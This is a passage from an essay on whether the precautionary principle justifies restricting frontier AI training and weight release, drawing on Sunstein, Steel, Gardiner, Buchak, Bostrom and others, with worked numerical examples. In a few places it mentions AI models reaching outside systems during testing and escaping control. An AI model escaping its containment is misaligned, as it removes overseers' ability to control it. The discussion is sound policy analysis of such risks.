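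The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether minimax regret or maximin better captures precaution. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson's counterexample is a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would do some harm to animals that drink from the lake. Under minimax regret, one should add the chemical. Under maximin, one should leave the lake alone, because adding the chemical risks the worst outcome, in which the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice.

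Options can tie under maximin even without a rival. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, objects that real policies make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, so every option has the same worst case and maximin cannot choose between them. The −10 in the table assumes that the check catches every uncontrollable model. If it catches only nine in ten, a disaster remains possible and maximin no longer requires the check, although the expected-value cut-off rises only from 2.9% to 3.3%.

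### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in 2006, using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Gardiner's "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" applies maximin when:

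- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. He thought climate change met these conditions, partly because the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions.

Frontier AI plausibly meets the condition that policymakers lack probabilities for the outcomes, though Phillips-Robins denies that they ever do. Phillips-Robins argues that officials have to choose, and that each choice is an implicit bet on how likely a disaster is, so they would do better to state their estimates and improve them. Sunstein replies that probabilities inferred from choices may not mean anything, since an observer could also infer them from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers.

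A regulator often doesn't need to settle this dispute. If it can defend a range for p of 5% to 50%, the whole range is above the 2.9% cut-off, and a regulator using expected value would already require proof of safety. Sunstein recommends a similar method, *breakeven analysis*, for uncertainty within bounds. Maximin would change the decision only if some of the range were below the cut-off.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Stewart (2024) asks in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay major improvements in millions of lives. Slowing research could do both, and patients who die before a treatment arrives would never benefit from it.

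A defender of requiring proof of safety can answer that the requirement delays most of the gains without giving them up, preserving 70 of the 100 in the example. This holds only if companies can meet the standard of proof. If none ever can, the requirement yields −10 in both of the original cases, and the cut-off rises from 2.9% to 10%.

Another defence, which the encyclopedia attributes to Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This is plausible for human extinction but much less so for a wave of cyberattacks. Even for extinction it is questionable because, as Phillips-Robins points out, people accept some risk of dying for the sake of other things.

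The remaining condition requires both that the other options risk an unacceptable outcome and that the option maximin selects guarantee a tolerable one. Losing control of a powerful model is clearly unacceptable, but waiting doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome if a careless rival is close behind. The leading companies are so close together that a rival could plausibly catch up during a delay. It is much less clear whether that rival would be careless enough to cause a catastrophe.

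Writers disagree about how realistic a threat has to be. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedent, and distinguishes it from probability. Phillips-Robins thinks any sensible threshold needs numbers. For example, a 0.01% risk of a nuclear power accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not.

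### Peterson's incoherence proof

Even a more flexible rule than maximin may conflict with other standards of good decision-making. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the more powerful of Peterson's two proofs, which derives a contradiction from four premises:

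- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither likelihood is negligible, the safer act is preferable.
- **Trade-offs (the "Archimedean condition"):** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** if one act does at least as well as another whatever happens, the second is not preferable to the first.
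- **Order:** the decision-maker can rank all acts consistently.

The main conflict is between the first two premises. A fast training plan might be more likely than a slower one to produce medical breakthroughs, but also more likely to end in catastrophe. If regulators accept trade-offs, they must be indifferent between some pair of plans like these. But under the precaution premise, they must prefer the safer plan in every such pair.

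Boyer-Kassem replies that the proof assumes too much. It requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but many people want to use the precautionary principle when that list is missing, as it was for CFCs and the ozone layer. The trade-off premise also assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for fatal outcomes, which the principle is meant to rule out. Boyer-Kassem thinks Peterson's formula fits the intuition behind precaution poorly because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He defended these objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* after Peterson responded.

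The point about missing outcomes matters for AI because a model may have a capability that nobody has thought to test for. It does not help with dangers that regulators can already list, such as biological weapons. On trade-offs, Stewart has since derived the contradiction from much weaker premises, without assuming that decision-makers can compare all outcomes. His proof needs only one case in which it is acceptable to choose the option substantially more likely to end in catastrophe. Anyone who keeps Peterson's precaution premise must therefore reject every such choice, however large the benefit.

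Most defenders of the principle want to allow some trade-offs, which they can do by ignoring small risks. Stefánsson (2018) proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that this creates other problems. Suppose a regulator ignores any *increase* in catastrophic risk below a certain size, and a company proposes a series of models, each slightly more useful and slightly more dangerous than the last. The regulator prefers each model to the one before it. But the total increase in risk is large enough to count, so the regulator also prefers the first model to the final one, which makes its preferences circular.

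Ignoring every *risk* below a fixed threshold avoids the circle, but the regulator must then evaluate all the policies or products it will ever consider together, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. This requirement is awkward for any system that approves AI models individually. His results do not apply to complete ignorance, where nobody can compare likelihoods, and he accepts that defenders may reject some of his conditions.

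In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos doubts that it makes sense to search for a single rule. Thalos argues, against Gardiner, that precaution consists of many separate practices, each appropriate at a different stage between confronting a dilemma and resolving it, and that they can't be ranked by strength. Much of what AI developers do fits this view. For example, securing the weights before pretraining and pausing a run when a monitor raises an alarm are both precautions, but neither requires comparing worst cases.

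### Caution without maximin

A regulator can give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, does this with *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a choice with two outcomes, ordinary expected value starts with the value of the worse outcome and adds the improvement the better one would bring, multiplied by the probability of the better one. Under Buchak's method, a cautious person multiplies the improvement by a smaller number, such as the square of that probability, so a 90% chance of the better outcome counts as 81%.

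Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, but Buchak suggests, with some hesitation, that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. In the original training example, roughly that much caution lowers the cut-off from 2.9% to about 1.2%. Maximin in effect lowers it to zero. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

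Buchak argues for caution in public policy when we make choices on behalf of other people. If we do not know how much risk someone would accept, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. A carpool driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but not to make the repair and arrive late. Buchak applies this to future generations, who cannot consent to the risks of climate change. It also seems to apply to members of the public whom an AI developer puts at risk without asking. However, the argument does not settle whether to proceed with AI if both proceeding and holding back could lead to disaster, because caution gives extra weight to both outcomes.

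Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes risk aversion from *ambiguity aversion*, which means assuming unfavourable probabilities when precise ones are unavailable. She thinks risk aversion is the better foundation for precaution. The difference would matter as the science of AI improved. If experts agreed that a training run had exactly a 2% chance of disaster, ambiguity aversion would no longer be a reason to stop it. A sufficiently risk-averse regulator would still require proof of safety, because 2% is above its cut-off.

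### Where cost-benefit analysis breaks down

Expected value has problems of its own when the worst case is extreme. One is *fat tails*, where extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Phillips-Robins uses American share prices from 1871 to 2021 as an example. The largest monthly rise was about 50%, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread predicts a maximum of around 16%. Extreme events are rare in any data set, so analysts struggle to estimate how fat a tail is. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected cost of climate change infinite. That would imply that society should spend almost everything it has on preventing a catastrophe.

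Phillips-Robins considers infinite losses implausible because extinction limits how bad things can get. But the analyst must then choose a finite value for extinction, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If the disaster in the training example is valued at −100,000 instead of −1,000, the cut-off falls from 2.9% to 0.03%.

A second problem is *fanaticism*, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Before physicists built certain particle accelerators, some scientists suggested there was a tiny chance that one would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone could have been a reason to ban them. Maximizing expected value can therefore be nearly as extreme as maximin when the possible losses are large enough.

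Phillips-Robins recommends that American agencies start with cost-benefit analysis, but wants a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. For AI, officials would have to explain how a model might escape control and why the proposed check would make that less likely. Outsiders can examine such an explanation more easily than a bare probability estimate of 0.03%.

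### Maximin as advice on AI

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) recommends maximin for AI outright. Tokson, a law professor, describes AI as a "prime example" of a technology that calls for it, because its future is uncertain and, in a survey he cites, most experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that nobody can quantify this risk and that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs.

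Tokson answers in part that forecasters can divide the risk into steps and look for precedents for each. Machines already outperform people at chess and Go, AI systems have done things their makers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. But the better these estimates are, the less we need maximin. At a probability of 10%, requiring a showing of safety already has the higher expected value in the original example, 62 compared with −10. The survey figure covers advanced AI in general, so the figure for a single training run could be much lower. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impeded were likely to outweigh the harms, a comparison that strict maximin does not allow.

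Sunstein is more wary of maximin, because a society that followed it against every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to spend on lesser harms, including some with a 90% chance of happening. He advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. He also advises them to consider the best case, which "may promise miracles". He still thinks strong precautions against AI are reasonable when the possible catastrophe is real and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of those precautions later prove unnecessary.

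In practice, Tokson's and Sunstein's approaches may support similar laws. Tokson's example of a suitable law is California's 2024 bill on frontier models, which he describes as a small step towards basic safety requirements, and Sunstein's questions could well justify a measure that imposes little burden. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before training it could be much more burdensome. Sunstein's questions are the better guide for that decision, because they require a regulator to estimate how long the delay would last and what would be lost as a result.

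## The objection that precaution also forbids precaution

A requirement to prove safety can do harm of its own, for instance by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, built the best-known objection to the precautionary principle on this fact. His target was a strong version, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In outline, the argument is:

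1. The principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm.
2. Regulating an activity may cause serious harm.
3. Leaving the activity unregulated may also cause serious harm.
4. So the principle forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

Regulation can cause harm. Slow drug approval keeps useful medicines from patients. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

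Sunstein's example was a proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might, at worst, cause more than 100 deaths a year. Each year, the new limit would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. By one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death through lost income, so the new limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Another estimate is one death per $50 million, which would mean four a year. Sunstein endorsed none of these disputed figures. But a regulator who must avoid any step that might plausibly cause deaths cannot choose either limit.

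Cass Sunstein thought people overlook the risks that precautions create because they weigh losses more heavily than forgone gains and look at one danger at a time. People could make the same mistake with AI. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would be easy to identify, but nobody could name the patients who died because restrictions on AI delayed a drug by two years.

Some philosophers reply that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel points out that this reply backfires, because a government acts when it regulates. If it stops a company's training run, the duty not to cause harm applies to any harm that results, while only the weaker duty to prevent harm supports protecting the public from the company's model.

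The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, from the economist Alan Randall, who accuses Sunstein of assuming that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. The first complaint is partly fair, since many versions of the principle cover only serious harm, although Sunstein did require some minimal scientific plausibility. The second misses the argument, which needs only that both risks are large enough to trigger the principle. If training had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and waiting had a 1% chance, a principle triggered by a 1% chance would forbid both, unless it compared the two risks.

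### Catastrophes that cancel out

Neil Manson attacked a version of the precautionary principle that needs even less evidence. Under what he called the "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest and rewards those who follow the evidence, so the two possibilities cancel out.

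The same thing happens with a training run when one person imagines that the model will exterminate humanity and another imagines a plague that only this model could have stopped. If only possibility counts, both stories have equal force, and the principle supports both stopping the run and allowing it.

Sunstein's argument relies on plausible harms on both sides, whereas Manson's needs only imagination. Requiring some evidence therefore answers Manson but not necessarily Sunstein.

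### A threshold of realistic possibility

Hopster (2021) argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle applies only to harms that are realistic possibilities. For those harms, a regulator may accept weaker evidence when the harm is worse. Hopster's example of a fear that doesn't meet the realistic possibility requirement is that 5G phone networks cause enormous damage to health. It has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined damage is irrelevant.

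The philosopher Huw Price proposes a different threshold. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it, and that commentators on AI have neglected this. The rule is sensible for most dangers, but for human extinction the threshold could fall so low that almost any story would meet it. That would bring back Manson's problem, which Hopster's minimum prevents.

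There is some evidence that humans could lose control of a frontier model, since models have already reached outside systems during testing. There is no comparable evidence for a plague that only one model can stop. But delaying AI could realistically delay medical advances, so a plausibility threshold excludes only the most fanciful harms of waiting.

Carter and Peterson found a problem with applying any such threshold. Suppose someone estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is right. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion. The less we trust the estimate, the smaller the danger appears, which is absurd.

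Hopster answers that multiplication works if we first settle on the worst realistic case and keep it fixed. Doubts about a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre may justify planning for up to two. But once two metres is the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for it is a reason to worry less. This method is hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about the worst realistic case.

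A simpler answer to the arithmetic is to include the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. Suppose testers estimate a one-in-a-million chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, but there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. A regulator may have no good figure for that possibility, but it can at least see that a low estimate from unreliable tests does not show that the danger is below the threshold.

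### Steel's two tests

Steel agrees that a threshold is not enough, because a precaution's own harms may cross it too. He also rejects Per Sandin's suggestion that we judge a precaution only by the danger it addresses. On Sandin's view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious side effect when making the decision. An AI regulator that considered only accidents, and not the medicines its rules might delay, would make the same mistake.

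His own solution is to require precautions to be proportionate to the threat, which he defines by two tests:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly is preferable.

Climate change shows how the tests work. Steel calls its possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. An effective carbon tax would cut world output an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule against risking catastrophe can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

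In his review of Steel's book, Manson objected that Steel never makes clear what counts as a health or economic catastrophe, or how to compare the two. He also worried about counting the same harm two or three times. Scientists might interpret their evidence cautiously, and regulators might then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report. In AI, testers might already have allowed for determined attackers, and a regulator unaware of this might add its own safety margin. Testers can remedy this by reporting their results with and without the cautious assumption.

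### What delay could cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stark case against delay. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%.

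Bostrom's more elaborate models account for progress in safety and for quality of life, but he too concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Yet under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which leaves room for a safety check after training but not before it.

Leaving out future generations makes a great difference, because extinction would deprive all of them of their lives. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that the best timing overall depends on factors he did not cover. Not all existing people stand to gain from haste either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*,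 he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Precaution could also let rivals take the lead. ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself*, from a foundation that promotes free-market economics, warns that the many state AI bills threaten America's technological advantage. A purely commercial loss would be costly but not catastrophic, whereas losing the lead to a developer that takes fewer precautions could be catastrophic. Supporters of a halt accept this point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for global enforcement because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

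Waiting also prolongs the danger from models that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this exposure as a drawback of any pause and weighs it against the protection that safety research brings later. The exposure falls faster if a laboratory uses the pause to learn more about safety.

### Applying the tests to a training run

A precautionary rule might restrict any activity that could realistically cause a catastrophe, defined as severe harm to many millions of people. Such a rule would plausibly cover training a frontier model. Whether it would also cover delaying that training depends on how long the delay lasts.

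Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose the model would eventually lead to treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths. A six-week delay would result in about 70,000 additional deaths, a one-year delay 600,000 and a ten-year ban six million. These are all terrible losses, but only the ban comes near the rule's definition of a catastrophe. The rule can therefore support a short delay without contradicting itself, though it may forbid a long ban. If the rule covered every serious harm, it would forbid even the six-week delay. The figures are probably too high when only one company has to wait, since a competitor's model might lead to the same treatments.

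Careless rivals are a harder case. If a rival could realistically overtake the developer during the delay and lose control of its own model, the rule forbids the delay as well as the training. Maximin produces a similar tie. Under Steel's approach, the regulator can demand better evidence for both dangers equally, until only one meets the standard. If there were good evidence that models like this one escape their controls, but only conjecture about the rival, the case for delay would still hold.

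If the evidence on both sides is equally good, or equally poor, no version of the rule consistently recommends the delay, so on Steel's account the precautionary principle cannot justify it. The regulator could still look for a measure without this side effect, such as tighter security for the weights or a delay that binds the rival too. On efficiency grounds, the regulator should prefer the security measure if it offers as much protection for less money.

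### Innovation by default

Some critics want to replace the precautionary principle. Max More, a futurist, drafted an alternative after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. More argues that regulators should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and consider restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable. The 2005 revision adds a trigger for revisiting each decision once conditions may have changed.

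Max More argues that the precautionary principle would have prevented the use of electricity, X-rays and chlorinated water if people had applied it widely. This is a strong argument against requiring proof that a technology will do no harm, but a much weaker one against requiring acceptable safety. X-rays might well have met that standard with limits on the dose.

More's priorities conflict when applied to frontier AI. He favours action against immediate and more certain threats, which counts against restricting a training run, but also against irreversible threats, which counts in favour of restricting it. Because he also requires a significant probability of harm, a restriction is unjustified when nobody can justify a probability, and training may go ahead. The strong reading of the precautionary principle would prohibit training under the same uncertainty.

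Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, because people learn from mistakes and adapt, so society can address most problems later. His main example is the internet, which was closed to commerce until around 1990. Officials probably meant well, but could not imagine the online businesses and services they were holding back.

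Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are survivable. Thierer partly allows for this in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Losing control of a frontier model could be irreversible and catastrophic, but few people would call it highly probable in any single training run. His exception therefore leaves out most of the cases that worry advocates of precaution. More complains that precautionary rules forbid trial and error. dw2blog's *The rise of AI* (2023) replies that people who fear an AI catastrophe want to steer development without giving up its benefits.

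The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects to precaution on more practical grounds. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) contends that existing AI rules suit older systems built to analyse large data sets, and that generative models are too different for the same approach. It recommends rules for particular applications. Such rules make sense for a medical chatbot, whose dangers depend on how doctors and patients use it, but they do little about a model that is stolen or that escapes during training, before anyone has chosen an application.

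### Which forms survive

| Form of the principle | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Manson's catastrophe principle | No | Anyone can imagine a catastrophe on either side |
| Sunstein's strong version | No | Most regulations carry some plausible risk |
| Full understanding, or proof of harmlessness | No, if it also covers regulation | Nobody can fully understand a long delay or prove it harmless |
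| Duty to take some precaution | Yes, for suitable measures | Some precautions, such as better security, threaten little harm |
| Strong reading with a threshold of acceptable safety | Yes, if regulators compare training with waiting | Otherwise the delay may fail the same standard |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | Yes, but rarely applies | It requires a precaution that guarantees a tolerable outcome |
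| Realistic threshold with Steel's tests | Yes | It withholds any recommendation that would contradict itself |
| Weak reading | Yes | It requires no particular measure, so it cannot require contradictory ones |

Sunstein himself called the weak versions "unobjectionable and important". Steel doubts that surviving the objection helps Gardiner's restricted rule much, since critics can say that nobody needs a special principle to accept an option that is sure to avoid catastrophe and requires giving up little.

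The objection also has less force against a particular law than against a universal principle. A statute requiring drug companies to show that their products are safe applies to those companies, not to the legislature that passed it. It may delay good medicines for too long, but it does not contradict itself, and regulators do approve drugs under it. A law requiring AI developers to show safety before training would be coherent for the same reason. Its supporters would still have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes, which they cannot do by appealing to "better safe than sorry".

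## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A regulator can have good reason to delay something even when it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who leave the forests standing can still build the road later if it turns out to be worth more than the trees, but they cannot undo the felling if they learn afterward that the trees were worth more. Henry proved that planners who replace every unknown with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because they miss this difference.

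Economists call the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*, or loosely option value. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn more before making that commitment. The argument works for a regulator that maximises expected value, so accepting it doesn't require adopting maximin.

### A two-period example

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to publish its weights. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing the weights causes a loss of 100. If the model is safe, publishing brings a benefit of 10 in each period that the public has the weights. There are two periods, and the company can publish now or wait one period and then decide.

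| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better if the company will learn in the meantime whether the model is dangerous. Waiting gives up 9 in expected benefits and avoids an expected loss of 10. Waiting would still be better if the model stayed useful for twenty periods, because the company would give up only one of them. If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same danger later with less time left to benefit, so it should publish now.

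The result depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Publishing now is better than never publishing if the chance of danger is below 16.7%, and waiting for the truth is better than publishing now if it is above 9.1%. Option value changes the decision only between those figures. The accuracy of the company's tests matters just as much. If they catch only nine in ten dangerous models, waiting is worth 8, the same as publishing immediately.

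Economists have also found exceptions to the rule. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time.

### Sunstein's two principles

Cass Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids every choice. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he used option value to build a narrower principle that avoids this problem, the *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should give something up to keep open the option of preventing it later. There is a limit to how much they should give up, just as there is a limit to what an investor should pay for a financial option. For AI, the sacrifice might be a few months' delay before a company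 publishes a model's weights.

Almost every decision is irreversible in some sense, since nobody can get the time back, so the principle is useful only for losses that are large as well as permanent. Precautions can be irreversible too. A country that closes its coal plants early can't recover the money this costs, which is a reason to learn more before closing them.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that regulation itself is "stickier" than people expect, so a government that restricts AI early may find it hard to change course. They would rather have governments spend public money to keep their options open, by hiring experts, securing access to information and preparing flexible legal powers, while placing almost no burden on developers. They would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure was wasted. Their proposal would help a government respond quickly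 to a dangerous hosted model, but not recover weights that a company had already published, so it can supplement a delay in publishing weights but cannot replace one.

Sunstein's second proposal, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, calls for special precautions when the worst-case scenario could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons, none of which depends on learning more by waiting. People sometimes underestimate the expected harm from an unlikely catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and regulators may be unable to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

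Either principle can apply without the other. Publishing the weights of a weak model is irreversible but unlikely to be catastrophic. A powerful model on a company's own servers might help someone start a pandemic, even though the company could switch the model off the next day.

### When slow adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their mathematical model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but the longer none occurs, the less likely one seems.

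A planner who maximises expected value should adopt the technology in a sector when the immediate gain per year is greater than

μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck with it.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

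In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and η is one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where damage would be smallest and moves faster as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

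If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement can call for slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and when growth is fast, more of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. The result depends on large damages, and in a sector where the damage would be smaller than the output gained, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

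In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most dangerous uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by barring the technology only from the sectors where it could do the most damage, until the risk is low enough.

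The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the two economists stress how uncertain their inputs are. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Two other assumptions matter more for a law on frontier models. The economists assume that society learns about the danger over time even if few people use the technology, and that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it. The result therefore supports restricting the use of AI while its development continues. A bar on training would stop some of that development and might also stop the learning, and the calculation includes neither loss.

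### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenged the first of these assumptions. He called learning that needs no public use "lab learning" and contrasted it with "learning by doing", in which harms are discovered only once people use the technology. Suppose each period of use brings a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a net loss of 4 if it is harmful. A regulator considering only one period should allow use if the chance of harm is below 20%. If the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful and the regulator can then withdraw it, the regulator should allow that period at any chance up to about 33%, because a good result shows that a second period would be safe.

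When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from early use should lead a regulator who was inclined to allow the technology to start more slowly. A regulator who was inclined to refuse it may do better to permit a little use as an experiment. Learning in the lab also gives the first regulator a reason to slow down when adoption is irreversible, but otherwise does not affect how much early use to allow.

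Both kinds of learning plausibly apply to AI. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen. Gans doubts that laboratory tests can show how a new social media algorithm will eventually change users' behaviour, or whether students will study less or find new ways to learn.

A limited release can provide some of the benefits of both. In the earlier example, suppose the company keeps the weights and offers the model to a tenth of its potential users for one period. If the trial reveals the truth, and both the benefit and the harm are a tenth as large while it runs, it is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, nearly as much as learning in the laboratory. But if one malicious user is enough to cause the whole loss of 100, the trial is worth −0.1, and the company should not run it.

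Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, centre their proposal on such trials. When uncertainty is high, the regulator would require a test on a limited number of users, then use the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may sincerely believe that their products are safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator cannot set the right tax without knowing those beliefs. They cite Project Glasswing as a real trial, in which Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

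Their calculation assumes that harm to the public rises in proportion to the number of users, which fits misinformation much better than biological weapons. They also find that if a release cannot be reversed, the two-stage process becomes a single decision at the outset to allow or forbid the release.

### Which acts are reversible

The value of waiting therefore depends on exactly what the company wants to do.

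| Act | Can the company reverse it? | What could it learn by waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted service | Mostly: it can withdraw the model, though not the harm already done | What tests reveal, though some problems appear only in use |
| Publishing the weights | No | How the model behaves in tests and as a hosted service |
| Letting someone steal the weights | No | How to improve its security |
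| Letting a model act harmfully during training | It can stop the run, but perhaps not the effects | How to isolate and monitor the training environment |

The case for waiting is weakest for a hosted service. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model after losses of only 20, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, compared with 9 for waiting. This assumes that someone notices the danger in time, and withdrawing the model would not eliminate a pathogen that a user has already made.

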